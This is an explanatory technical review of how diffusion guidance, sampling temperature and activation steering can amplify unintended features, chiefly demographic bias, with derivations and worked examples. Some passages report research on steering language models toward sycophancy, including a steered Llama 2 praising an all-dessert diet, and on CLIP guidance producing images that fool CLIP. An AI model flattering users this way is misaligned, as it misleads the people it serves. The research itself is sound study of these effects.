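# Do guidance strength, temperature and activation steering exaggerate unintended features a model has learned?

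## Guidance, temperature and steering, and what they might exaggerate

An image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt, such as "a photo of an engineer", into a picture. Most generators have a setting called the guidance scale, which controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. At a low value, the picture might show a person in an ordinary room. At a higher value, hard hats and machinery appear more reliably. The person may also be a man more often, although the prompt didn't mention gender.

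Men made up 80.7 percent of American engineers in the 2025 labour statistics that *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) uses for comparison. A network that learns from pictures of engineers will probably learn to associate them with men as well as with hard hats. Does stronger guidance then strengthen only what the user asked for, or also whatever the model has learned to associate with it? The same question applies to two settings in language models: the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours likely words, and the strength of a steering vector, which researchers add to the model's internal activity to change its behaviour.

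### Guidance in image models

Most of the work on guidance concerns diffusion models. Training one means adding random noise to real images in varying amounts and teaching a network to predict that noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step until a clean image remains (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021, *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*).

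The predicted noise can also be used to estimate the score, ∇ log p(x), where x is the noisy image and p(x) is its probability density. The estimate is the predicted noise divided by the noise level, with the sign flipped. The score is a gradient, so it gives the direction in which the log-density rises fastest. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes it as indicating how to nudge samples toward more likely regions.

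Guidance changes the direction of the nudge. In classifier guidance, a separate classifier learns to recognise classes in noisy images, and the sampler adds the classifier's gradient to the score:

guided score = ∇ log p(x) + w ∇ log p(y | x)

Here y is the requested class and w is the guidance scale. Dhariwal and Nichol tested this on a model trained on ImageNet photos without class labels. At a scale of 1, the classifier gave the requested classes probabilities of around 50 percent, but the images didn't look like those classes. At a scale of 10, the probabilities approached 100 percent, and a request for a Pembroke Welsh corgi produced convincing corgis. The images also became less varied. Recall, which measures how much of the range of real images the generated ones cover, fell from 0.65 to 0.44.

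The guidance scale multiplies the pull of the classifier's estimate of fit, which can differ from the user's idea of a corgi. The classifier can give a score of 50 percent to a picture without a convincing corgi in it. If lawns raise the estimate because corgis often stand on them, the scale multiplies the pull toward lawns too.

Classifier-free guidance, now the usual method, does away with the separate classifier. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train a single network and blank out the label at random during training, so that it learns to predict noise both with and without one. For the text-to-image system GLIDE, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, replaced 20 percent of captions with empty text in a fine-tuning stage. The sampler then computes both predictions at every step and extrapolates:

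guided prediction = ε(x, ∅) + w [ε(x, y) − ε(x, ∅)]

In this formula ε is the predicted noise, y the prompt and ∅ the empty prompt. The prediction without the prompt is called the null branch. The bracketed term takes the place of the classifier. With perfect predictions, it would be proportional to the gradient of log [p(x | y) / p(x)], and Ho and Salimans call that ratio of densities an implicit classifier. They also warn that with real networks, the difference between two learned predictions need not be the gradient of any classifier.

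In the engineer example, how the model's engineers compare with the null branch matters more than how they compare with an even split of men and women. If men are more common among the engineers than among the people the model draws with no prompt, the bracketed term includes maleness, and w multiplies it. If men are less common among the engineers, guidance pushes toward women, even when most of the engineers are men.

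### One scale, several conventions

Throughout, w = 1 means plain conditional sampling, w = 0 means the prompt is ignored, and values above 1 strengthen the prompt's influence. GLIDE and the survey *On the Design Fundamentals of Diffusion Models* (2023) use the same convention. Ho and Salimans, and Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues in *How I Met Your Bias* (2026), instead write the guided prediction as (1 + w) ε(x, y) − w ε(x, ∅). Adding 1 to their values converts them to the scale used here, so their 4 is 5. Values in everyday use are well above 1. Kim and colleagues list defaults of 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2.

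Kim and colleagues apply classifier guidance to celebrity faces, using an image model that never receives the label, so the unguided setting, w = 0, produces faces in general rather than blond faces. Going from 0 to 1 makes the sampler take account of the label, and since blond people in this collection are mostly women, even a perfect model should produce more women as w rises to 1. Only the change beyond 1 is exaggeration, so a sweep that starts at 0 mixes exaggeration with the expected increase.

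### Temperature in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For every possible next token i the network produces a number, the logit z_i. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, after the temperature T has divided them:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At temperature T = 1, the sampler uses the model's own probabilities. Lower values favour tokens that are already likely, so if two words have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, these become roughly 69 and 31 percent at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the sampler picks the most likely token every time. Values above 1 flatten the distribution, making unlikely tokens more probable.

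Guidance began partly as a substitute for temperature. Ho and Salimans report that obvious ways to lower a diffusion model's temperature, such as scaling its scores or reducing the noise during sampling, gave blurry, low-quality images. Unlike guidance, temperature has no null branch, so lowering it favours whatever is already likely in context, for whatever reason. If "he" is already the most likely pronoun after "the engineer said that", a low temperature makes it even more likely relative to other pronouns. By the same arithmetic, a rare unwanted word should become rarer as the temperature falls and more common as it rises.

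### Activation steering

Between input and output, a language model represents text as long lists of numbers, its hidden activations. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to them at a chosen layer while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v the steering vector and α the steering strength. At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and negative values steer the model away from the behaviour.

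Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, compute v from pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question. One ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The researchers record the activations at that letter, subtract, and average over N pairs:

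v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, answer with the behaviour) − a(question, answer without it)]

One of their vectors captures sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. When a user proposed eating dessert at every meal, Llama 2 7B with the vector added at strength 2 called this a great idea. At −2 it declined to recommend the diet.

Subtraction cancels whatever the two prompts share, but not a confound, meaning something that varies together with the behaviour. If the flattering examples are longer than the honest ones, v will partly reflect length as well as flattery. Precautions only help with confounds that somebody has thought of. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) controls for length by dropping the longest and shortest examples from each class until the average lengths match. The answer letter is another possible confound, since Panickssery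 and colleagues found that activations always separate by letter. For this reason, both prompts of a pair end with the same answer token in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026).

The intended behaviour does not always increase with α either. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, Panickssery and colleagues found that adding the hallucination vector at strength 1 raised the average probability of the answer matching that behaviour from 0.54 to 0.78, but adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60.

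Steering strengths aren't comparable across papers either, and an α of 2 can be a mild push in one paper but a very strong one in another. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, scale each vector to unit length, include a factor that evens out magnitudes across layers, and steer the prompt as well as the reply. Panickssery and colleagues steer only the tokens after the prompt.

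### Features nobody asked for

An unintended feature is a pattern that the user did not request and that the model learned either along with the intended concept or elsewhere in training. Whether a feature counts as unintended depends on the request, so maleness does not count when someone types "a male engineer".

Demographic bias is the most studied kind of unintended feature. Roos and colleagues define a bias attribute as one that is spuriously correlated with the requested attribute in the data, as gender may be with "surgeon" or "nurse". They call male surgeons and female nurses bias-aligned, and female surgeons and male nurses bias-conflicting. Such associations can survive heavy filtering. Nichol and colleagues removed images containing people from the training data for a small public version of GLIDE, and it still generated more pink toys and stuffed animals for "toys for girls" than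 for "toys for boys". They also remarked in 2021 that classifier-free guidance amplified the model's biases.

Other unintended features are proxies, cues that stand in for the goal. For example, GLIDE's developers also tried guiding images with CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a caption. This raised CLIP scores much more than classifier-free guidance did, but human judges preferred the classifier-free images for both realism and match to the caption. For caption match, the classifier-free images had a rating of about 111 on the Elo scale, a rating system also used in chess, and the CLIP-guided images had about 29. Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was finding images that fooled CLIP.

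Language models can also have unwanted character traits, such as flattery or hostility. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, steering directions for traits like "evil" and sycophancy. Replies steered along the sycophancy direction range from mild agreeableness to absurd flattery. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task, can shift these traits in unwanted ways, so a model may already have an unwanted trait to some degree before anyone steers it.

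### Amplified compared with what?

Amplification is a rise, relative to a baseline, in how often or how strongly a feature appears. Two baselines are in common use, the model's output at its neutral setting and its training data, and they can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose that 80 percent of the engineers in a model's training images are men, and that the model draws 70 percent men at its neutral setting, w = 1, and 78 percent at w = 7. At w = 7, the model has amplified the male share by eight percentage points relative to its neutral setting but reduced it by two points relative to its training data.

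Kim and colleagues give this a compact form:

total bias = (share at w − share at w_ref) + (share at w_ref − target share)

They call the change in the first bracket guidance bias and the remainder model bias. The target may be the ratio in the data or an even split, depending on how one defines fairness. The reference scale w_ref is 1 for an ordinary model and 7.5 for a model already debiased at that scale. The corresponding neutral values for temperature and steering strength are T = 1 and α = 0.

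Measuring amplification against the training data is hard. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 haven't released their training data. Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned web images, but simply counting the engineers in those images isn't enough. Roos and colleagues cite a study by Seshadri and colleagues, who compared Stable Diffusion's output with its training images. Much of the apparent amplification came from a mismatch between the detailed captions in the data and the short, gender-neutral prompts in the test. Some amplification remained after Seshadri and colleagues corrected for this mismatch. Roos and colleagues chose not to make this correction in their own Stable Diffusion experiment, and report only how the bias changes between settings.

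That comparison needs only two batches of images from the same model and a way to label them, not the training data. Labelling mistakes partly cancel if they are equally common in both batches, but they may not be, because image quality varies with w. Kim and colleagues also discard images whose gender their classifier labels with less than 0.7 confidence, so which images they keep could depend on w too. Everything else also has to stay fixed. When Roos and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps for "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the bias-aligned share ranged from 0.949 to 0.987 without retraining.

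Claims of amplification often use neither baseline. A common method compares a model's output with real-world employment figures. Roos and colleagues object that this can't distinguish a model that exaggerates its training data from one that faithfully copies skewed data. The difference matters in practice because skewed training data calls for better data, whereas an effect of the setting calls for a change in how people sample.

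### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can show how a setting must affect a correlated feature if the model and the sampler behave ideally. Ideally, guidance samples from a tilted distribution, in which each image's probability is multiplied by a power of its fit to the prompt, and the effects can be derived by algebra. Real samplers only approximate this distribution. Kim and colleagues, for instance, prove a condition under which group shares in the distribution stay constant at every guidance scale, but they extend the proof to the images a sampler actually produces only in a simplified Gaussian case.

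Experiments with planted correlations can use both baselines, because the experimenters choose the correlation. Kim and colleagues colour handwritten digits red or green, with the red share rising from 20 percent for one digit to 80 percent for another. They can then reverse the colours in the classifier's training data without changing the image model, which isolates the effect of guidance. Such experiments lack realism, because coloured digits are very different from photographs of engineers.

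Some researchers change one setting of a released model and count the results. These sweeps cover the systems and settings that people use, but they usually support only a comparison with a neutral setting. Steering allows a broader sweep. Ong and colleagues steer one behaviour at a time and score 67, treating changes in the others as side effects. They first have to find the range of steering strengths (α) that keeps the text coherent, because excessive steering produces degenerate output, which doesn't count as an exaggerated trait.

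Researchers also amplify unwanted behaviour on purpose, for example by steering a model toward hostility. A positive result shows that the model can produce the behaviour when pushed toward it. It is weak evidence about ordinary use, where nobody is steering toward hostility and any increase would have to be a side effect of amplifying something else.

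## Theory: what stronger settings do to correlated features

If a model's predictions are exact and its sampler produces the distribution that the formulas describe, we can work out algebraically how each setting affects a feature that tends to accompany the prompt. For example, stronger guidance can turn a feature that appears in a minority of outputs into one that appears in a majority. The shares and probabilities in the worked examples below are illustrations, not measurements.

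### The distribution that guidance aims for

The guided score, ∇ log p(x) + w ∇ log p(y | x), is the gradient of log [p(x) p(y | x)^w]. So a sampler that follows the guided score is heading for the distribution

p_w(x | y) ∝ p(x) p(y | x)^w

where ∝ means "proportional to", since the right-hand side still needs dividing by its total to make the probabilities add up to 1. This is the tilted distribution, the unprompted density p(x) times a power of the implicit classifier, p(y | x).

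By Bayes' rule, p(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y) / p(x). Substituting this gives a second form, which Ramanan and Rajagopalan (2026), in *Probability-Flow Distillation*, use:

p_w(x | y) ∝ p(x | y) [p(x | y) / p(x)]^(w − 1)

At w = 1 the bracket disappears and leaves the ordinary prompted distribution. Above 1, the bracket gives more weight to images that the prompt makes more likely. If one image is ten times as likely with the prompt as without it, and another is equally likely either way, raising w from 1 to 2 multiplies the first image's probability relative to the second by 10, and raising it from 1 to 3 multiplies it by 100. These factors don't depend on how common either image was to begin with.

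*Cola2* (2026), a paper on a language model that uses guidance, notes that guidance scales between 0 and 1 weaken the prompt's influence. It also notes that the guided score matches the tilted distribution at each noise level separately, so the finished samples may not follow that distribution.

### Cooling everything, or only the classifier

Physicists would describe these distributions in terms of energy. The energy of an image is minus the logarithm of its density, so likely images have low energy. If E(x) is the energy without the prompt and E(x | y) the energy with it, the tilted distribution has, apart from a constant,

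guided energy = E(x) + w [E(x | y) − E(x)]

Cooling a system to temperature T multiplies its whole energy by 1/T, which amounts to raising its density to the power 1/T. Guidance multiplies only the difference in the bracket. *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) writes the general case as a base density times exp(−βE) and calls β the inverse temperature. If E is the negative log of the classifier's probability, β has the same role as w, and β = 1 gives the ordinary prompted distribution.

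These two kinds of cooling affect common features differently. Suppose most of a model's pictures have blue skies, with or without the prompt. Cooling the whole prompted distribution will generally make blue skies even more common. Guidance doesn't change how common they are, as long as pictures with and without blue skies fit the prompt equally well.

Ho and Salimans illustrate the effect of guidance with three classes of points in a plane, each a round Gaussian cloud. As guidance gets stronger, the points of each class move away from the other classes and concentrate where a classifier would be most confident. Lowering the temperature would only shrink each cloud toward its centre, where the most typical points lie. Guidance instead favours the points that are easiest to tell apart from the other classes, so it exaggerates the differences between the classes.

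Cooling a whole diffusion model also takes more than multiplying its score by 1/T. Rissanen, OuYang and colleagues (2025), in *Progressive Tempering Sampler with Diffusion*, explain that this simple scaling is correct only for clean data, because adding noise and raising a density to a power don't commute. They approximate a cooler distribution by extrapolating from two models trained at higher temperatures:

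cooler score ≈ (1 + k) × score at T₁ − k × score at T₂

Here T₂ is the higher of the two temperatures, and k is a positive number that depends on how low the target temperature is. They note that the formula resembles classifier-free guidance. But guidance subtracts an unprompted distribution, which cools only the classifier, whereas their formula subtracts a hotter version of the same distribution, which cools the whole distribution.

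Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) caution in the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* that even "cooling the classifier" is a loose description. For any one image, a classifier's probabilities must add up to 1 across the labels. Raising them to a power changes that total by an amount that differs from image to image, and guidance does not divide by the new total to bring it back to 1.

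The omission matters once the classifier is fairly sure. Say a classifier with two labels, "engineer" and "not an engineer", gives one picture a 0.9 chance of showing an engineer and another picture 0.6. Guidance at w = 3 favours the first by (0.9 / 0.6)³, or about 3.4 to 1. A properly cooled classifier would give the pictures 0.999 and 0.77, a ratio of only 1.3. At w = 10 the guidance ratio is about 58, while the cooled classifier gives both pictures nearly the same chance, close to 1. Guidance therefore still amplifies small differences in fit when both pictures plainly show engineers.

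### Which groups gain

A tilt also increases features that are correlated with the property it rewards. Lu and colleagues guided an image generator with an energy function that measured only how close a picture's hues were to red, green or blue. The backgrounds also changed to deserts, forests or skies that suited the colour.

To predict the size of such effects, sort all possible images into groups, such as men and women, and write π_a for the share of group a without a prompt. Adding up the tilted weights of all the images in group a gives π_a times the group's average of p(y | x)^w. Dividing by the same quantity for group b gives an identity that Kim and colleagues derive:

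odds of a against b at scale w = (π_a / π_b) × avg_a[p(y | x)^w] / avg_b[p(y | x)^w]

Here avg_a is the average over the unprompted images in group a. At w = 0 both averages are 1, so the identity gives the unprompted odds, and at w = 1 it gives the prompted odds.

It becomes very simple if the classifier gives the same value to every man and the same value to every woman. Each increase of w by 1 then multiplies the odds by the same factor r, the prompted odds divided by the unprompted odds:

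odds at w = unprompted odds × r^w

Suppose 80 percent of the people a model draws when asked for engineers are men, so the odds are 4 to 1. If it draws equal numbers of men and women without a prompt, r is 4. The odds then rise to 16 to 1 at w = 2 and 64 to 1 at w = 3. The table compares this case with two other null branches, and with lowering the temperature of the whole prompted distribution. The last column treats each group as a single outcome.

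| Men without a prompt | Men at w = 1 | Men at w = 2 | Men at w = 3 | Men if T = 1/3 cools the whole prompted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 94% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 98.5% |
| 90% | 80% | 64% | 44% | 98.5% |

In the second row, the prompt doesn't change the share of men, so r is 1 and the share stays the same at every guidance scale. In the third row, r is below 1, and men lose their majority at a scale of about 2.7. Guidance exaggerates the difference from the null branch in either direction. Kim and colleagues also treat growth of the majority as a special case, in which guidance bias and model bias have the same sign.

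A minority feature can grow in the same way. If lawns appear in 10 percent of all pictures and 30 percent of corgi pictures, r is about 3.9. The share of corgi pictures with lawns rises to 62 percent at w = 2 and 86 percent at w = 3. Someone who checked the model at w = 1 would see lawns in 30 percent of corgi pictures and might not consider them a bias.

### When members of a group fit unequally

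The shares at w = 0 and w = 1 determine the shares at higher w only if all pictures in a group fit the prompt equally well. Suppose again that men and women are equally common without a prompt, and that every picture of a man has p(y | x) = 0.08. Of the pictures of women, 80 percent do not fit the prompt at all. The other 20 percent show women in workshops and have p(y | x) = 0.10, slightly higher than for any picture of a man.

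The averages are 0.08 for men and 0.02 for women, so the model still draws 80 percent men at w = 1. That share falls to 76 percent at w = 2, 72 percent at w = 3 and 48 percent at w = 7.5, because higher powers give more weight to the best-fitting pictures, which show women. If all pictures within each group fit equally well, the share of men would instead rise to 94 percent at w = 2.

Differentiating the group-odds identity shows that a small increase in w raises the odds of group a relative to group b if, among the pictures the model would produce at the current w, those in group a have a higher average log p(y | x) than those in group b. In the example, every woman who appears at w = 1 has a fit of 0.10 and every man 0.08, so the odds of a woman rise as w increases beyond 1.

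Two models can therefore have the same group shares at w = 0 and w = 1, but those shares can move in opposite directions at higher scales. This limits what we can predict from group shares alone, so the equal-fit formula needs to be tested in experiments with planted correlations. A bias might also rise at first and then fall back because one group has the higher average fit while another contains the few pictures that fit best.

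### When group shares stay fixed

Stronger guidance can change group shares even when the groups fit the prompt equally well on average. Suppose a model generates equal numbers of men and women without a prompt. Every man has a fit of 0.05, while half the women have a fit of 0 and the other half 0.10, so both groups average 0.05. At guidance strength w = 1, the shares remain 50:50, but the men's share falls to 33 percent at w = 2 and 20 percent at w = 3.

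Kim and colleagues instead require strong demographic parity, which means that the whole distribution of the guidance function is the same in every group. The guidance function is whatever the sampler raises to the power w, here p(y | x). For example, the proportion of pictures with a fit below 0.01 must be the same for men and women, as must the proportion below any other value.

Their theorem states that under this condition, the group ratios of the tilted distribution don't depend on w. The proof takes only a few lines:

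1. If p(y | x) has the same distribution in groups a and b, so does p(y | x)^w, for any w of 0 or more.
2. Two quantities with the same distribution have the same average, so avg_a[p(y | x)^w] = avg_b[p(y | x)^w].
3. The ratio of averages in the group-odds identity is then 1, and the odds at every w equal π_a / π_b.

Kim and colleagues present parity as a sufficient condition, but for an exact classifier it is also necessary. If the group odds are the same at every w, the averages of p(y | x), its square, its cube and every higher power must be equal in the two groups. Because p(y | x) always lies between 0 and 1, these averages determine its whole distribution, so the distribution must also be the same in both groups.

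When the theorem's condition holds, the odds stay fixed at π_a / π_b, their value without a prompt. A model that meets the condition must therefore generate the same proportion of men when prompted for engineers as it does without a prompt. With a 50:50 null branch, no classifier can satisfy parity and also produce 80 percent male engineers at w = 1.

Keeping the share at its w = 1 value requires changing what guidance subtracts. For classifier-free guidance, Kim and colleagues' method, StayFair, does this by shifting the empty prompt along a direction between "male" and "female" in the text encoder. When the null branch has about as many men as the prompted images, the case resembles the second row of the table, where stronger guidance changes nothing. For classifier guidance, they instead penalize the classifier during training when its output distribution differs between groups.

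Autoguidance, which Kim and colleagues compare with their own variant, replaces the null branch with a weaker model that receives the same prompt. By the same algebra, it exaggerates whatever the stronger model does differently from the weaker one. If both draw 80 percent male engineers and fit is equal within each group, the share stays at 80 percent. However, because both models receive the prompt, the difference between them no longer isolates the prompt's effect. Kim and colleagues report that autoguidance reduces guidance bias but improves the match to the prompt less.

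### What the guidance results assume

The most doubtful assumption is that the model's two densities are accurate. The implicit classifier is a ratio, so an error in the null branch matters as much as an error in the prompted prediction. If the null branch underestimates how common men are, r will be too large and guidance will amplify a difference that isn't in the data. Ho and Salimans say it isn't obvious that inverting a generative model with Bayes' rule should give a useful classifier. When the model is wrong, such a classifier can remain wrong even with unlimited data.

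The calculation also assumes that the empty prompt represents images in general. Kim and colleagues use an empty string for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a space for FLUX.2, and end-of-text and padding tokens for Stable Diffusion 3. These inputs might not produce the same mix of men and women even in the same model, and every row of the table depends on the null branch's mix.

The identity also requires the sampler to reach the tilted distribution. Lu and colleagues show that several common energy guidance methods use the wrong correction at intermediate noise levels, which changes the final samples. Finally, the identity assumes that every picture belongs to a recognisable group.

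### Temperature and rare behaviour

With just two outcomes, the starting share determines what a change of temperature does. Dividing the logits by T raises each probability to the power 1/T before rescaling, and the odds become

odds at T = (odds at T = 1)^(1/T)

An 80:20 split at T = 1 becomes 94:6 at T = 0.5 and 67:33 at T = 2. A behaviour with a 1 percent chance at T = 1 rises to about 9 percent at T = 2 and falls to about 0.01 percent at T = 0.5. If a long reply contains 50 independent choices of this kind, the chance that the behaviour appears at least once is about 40 percent at T = 1 and 99 percent at T = 2.

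High temperature also makes rare, harmless outputs more likely. If a spelling mistake had the same 1 percent probability as the unwanted behaviour, its probability would also rise to 9 percent. An increase at T = 2 is therefore poor evidence that a model has a hidden tendency toward the behaviour, unless equally rare but harmless outputs increase by less.

With more than two outcomes, the effect of temperature also depends on how the probability is divided among them. Suppose the 1 percent is spread evenly over ten insulting words and one harmless word has the remaining 99 percent. At T = 2 the insults together reach 24 percent, compared with 9 percent if there were only one insulting word. If there is one insulting word and 99 harmless words, each with 1 percent, all the words are equally likely and changing the temperature has no effect.

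### One token at a time, or the whole text

Lowering the temperature for each token separately is different from lowering it for the text as a whole. Suppose a reply begins with A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has six equally likely continuations, so each complete text beginning with A has probability 0.1. B has only one continuation, so its complete text has probability 0.4.

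Now set T = 0.5, which squares the probabilities. The two rules give A and B these weights:

| | Weight of A | Weight of B | More likely opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling each token | (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1)² = 0.36 | 0.4² = 0.16 | A, with 69% |
| Cooling the whole text | 6 × 0.1² = 0.06 | 0.4² = 0.16 | B, with 73% |

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that the token rule and the whole-text rule are equivalent. The token rule adds up the probabilities of everything that could follow, then raises the sum to a power. The whole-text rule raises the probability of each complete text to the power before adding, which favours openings with a few very likely continuations.

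*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes the difference to rescaling. At each step, the token rule divides by a total that depends on the preceding text. In the example, the total for the second step is 1/6 after A and 1 after B. Dividing by 1/6 multiplies the weight of every text beginning with A by six, which is enough to make A outweigh B again.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, a different paper with the same main title, prove that the two distributions can overlap arbitrarily little, even for texts of two tokens. In one of their examples, the first token has two options. One has a probability of 9 percent and a single possible continuation, and the other has a probability of 91 percent and 10,000 equally likely continuations. At power 2, the rarer first token has a probability of 1 percent under the token rule and 99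 percent under the whole-text rule.

Ordinary temperature follows the token rule. Exact whole-text cooling is impractical because it requires summing over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly rewriting a draft from a random position onward and accepting or rejecting the new version according to its probability. They wanted to improve models' reasoning without further training, and their sampler nearly matched reinforcement learning on a set of mathematics problems. Their results concern problem solving, but the same mathematics applies to unwanted traits.

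Suppose 60 percent of a model's replies at T = 1 are flattering, in six equally likely versions, and the other 40 percent are one standard honest reply. If all the flattering replies begin with the same word and the honest one with another, low temperature makes flattery more common, as it did for A. If each flattering reply begins with a different word, the model has seven options at the first token, six flattering ones at 10 percent each and the honest one at 40 percent. The token rule then gives the same result as the whole-text rule, and flattery drops to 27 percent at T = 0.5. The two cases differ only in where the flattering versions diverge, so the share of flattering replies at T = 1 isn't enough to predict whether a lower temperature will raise or lower it.

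Guidance for text has a similar complication. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) gives the tilted distribution for a language model that generates text by gradually removing noise. For a single token, the sampler can sum the tilted weights over the whole vocabulary and rescale them, but a full sequence needs additional methods. Guiding each token separately can therefore produce group shares that differ from those the group-odds identity gives for complete outputs.

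### Steering and saturation

The simplest model of activation steering is a linear readout. It assumes that the log odds of a behaviour, meaning the logarithm of its odds, are a weighted sum of the activations, u·h + b, where u holds the weights and b is a constant. Adding αv to h then adds α(u·v) to the log odds. In terms of the odds themselves:

odds after steering = odds before steering × exp(α × overlap)

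The overlap between a steering vector v and a behaviour with weights u is the dot product u·v. Each behaviour has its own weights, so one steering vector can overlap strongly with the intended behaviour and more weakly with an unintended one.

Suppose the intended behaviour starts at 50 percent with an overlap of 1.0, and an unwanted behaviour starts at 1 percent with an overlap of 0.3.

| Steering strength α | Intended behaviour | Unwanted behaviour |
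|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 88% | 2% |
| 4 | 98% | 3% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 17% |
| 15 | almost 100% | 48% |

Up to α = 4, the vector seems well targeted. Between 4 and 10, the intended behaviour gains less than two percentage points because it is already almost at its maximum, while the unwanted behaviour gains about 14. Above roughly α = 4.5, each small increase adds more to the unwanted behaviour than to the intended one, even though the unwanted behaviour's overlap with the vector is less than a third as large.

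The effect comes partly from measuring probabilities rather than log odds. In log odds, the intended behaviour gains 10 units at α = 10 and the unwanted one only 3, so the vector is no less selective than at lower α. But users notice how often a behaviour occurs. A test that scores only the intended behaviour would show a flat line from α = 4 onward and miss most of the side effect. The same argument applies to guidance when fit is equal within groups, since the log odds then grow linearly with w.

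If v is the average activation for examples with the intended behaviour minus the average for examples without it, then under a linear readout its overlap with an unwanted behaviour is the average difference in that behaviour's log odds between the two sets. For example, a flattery vector made from flattering and honest replies that are equally hostile has zero overlap with hostility, however hostile the model is. Guidance likewise can't change a share that the prompt leaves unchanged. If the flattering replies are less hostile than the honest ones, the overlap is negative and steering towards flattery reduces hostility.

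Real networks can depart from this. The layers after the steered one aren't linear, so the overlap may change with α or with the prompt. The fall in sycophantic answers that Panickssery and colleagues saw in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat doesn't fit a linear readout with a positive overlap. Many language models also rescale their activations to a standard size at each layer. Once αv is much larger than h, this rescaling cancels most of any further increase in α, so the unwanted behaviour may level off well below 100 percent, if the text is still coherent at that strength.

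## Theory: what guided samplers actually produce

The group-odds identity describes the tilted distribution, but guided samplers don't produce that distribution, even when the model's predictions are exact. They can exaggerate a feature more or less than the tilted distribution does, and they can also shift features unrelated to the prompt.

### Noise and tilting in the wrong order

A diffusion sampler works down through a series of noise levels and needs the correct score at each one. To finish at the tilted distribution, it would have to tilt the clean densities first and then add noise. Guidance instead tilts the prompted and unprompted densities after noise has been added.

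Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, show the difference in an exactly solvable case where each "image" is a single number. The numbers follow a Gaussian centred on 0, with variance 2 without a prompt and variance 1 with it. The tilted distribution is a Gaussian with variance 2/(w + 1), which is 0.5 at w = 3.

Tilting first and then adding noise with variance 1 gives a variance of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. In the other order, which guidance uses, the noise raises the two variances to 2 and 3, and tilting at w = 3 gives 1 / (3/2 − 2/3) = 1.2. The score of a Gaussian centred on 0 is −x divided by its variance, so at this noise level guidance pulls samples toward 0 with 25 percent too much force.

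How much this narrows the results depends on the sampler. DDPM adds fresh random noise at every step, whereas DDIM is deterministic, so the starting noise alone fixes the image. Without guidance, the two produce the same distribution. With guidance, their variances in this example differ from each other and from the target:

| | Variance | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | 2 / (w + 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
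| Guided DDPM | (2 − 2^(2 − 2w)) / (2w − 1) | 1 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Guided DDIM | 2^(1 − w) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

In a second example, the unprompted distribution has two well-separated clusters and the prompt selects one of them. The implicit classifier assigns every clean sample to its cluster with near certainty, so tilting changes almost nothing. Both guided samplers still move the average of the selected cluster, and DDIM also makes the cluster lopsided. This happens because the clusters overlap at high noise levels, where the classification is less certain, so guidance shifts the samples before the clusters separate.

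### Guidance as a predictor and a corrector

Bradley and Nakkiran prove that, for DDPM with very small steps, each guided step combines two simpler ones, a predictor and a corrector. The predictor is an ordinary DDIM step toward the prompted distribution. The corrector is a step of Langevin dynamics, which moves a sample a little way along a score and adds some random noise. Enough Langevin steps would bring the samples into the distribution that the score belongs to.

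The proof comes down to counting scores. A DDPM step uses the guided score with twice the weight of a DDIM step, and

2 × (guided score at w) = prompted score + (guided score at 2w − 1)

The predictor accounts for the prompted score, which leaves a corrector with a guidance scale of 2w − 1. At w = 7.5, the corrector moves samples toward a noisy tilted distribution with a scale of 14, but it doesn't reach that distribution because it takes only one step at each noise level. When Bradley and Nakkiran ran Stable Diffusion XL with more Langevin steps per level, guidance appeared stronger at the same scale.

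The proof doesn't cover guided DDIM, which is more common in practice. Bradley and Nakkiran note that the two samplers seem to behave similarly on real images even though they differ greatly in theory, and they leave the reason as an open question.

### Samples at the far edge of a class

*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) studies where guided samples end up when the data come from two classes, such as one covering the numbers from 1 to 2 and another covering −2 to −1. Every number from 1 to 2 is certain to belong to the first class, so the distribution tilted toward that class is the same at every positive w. But under strong guidance with a deterministic sampler, almost all the samples end up close to 2, the end of the range furthest from the other class.

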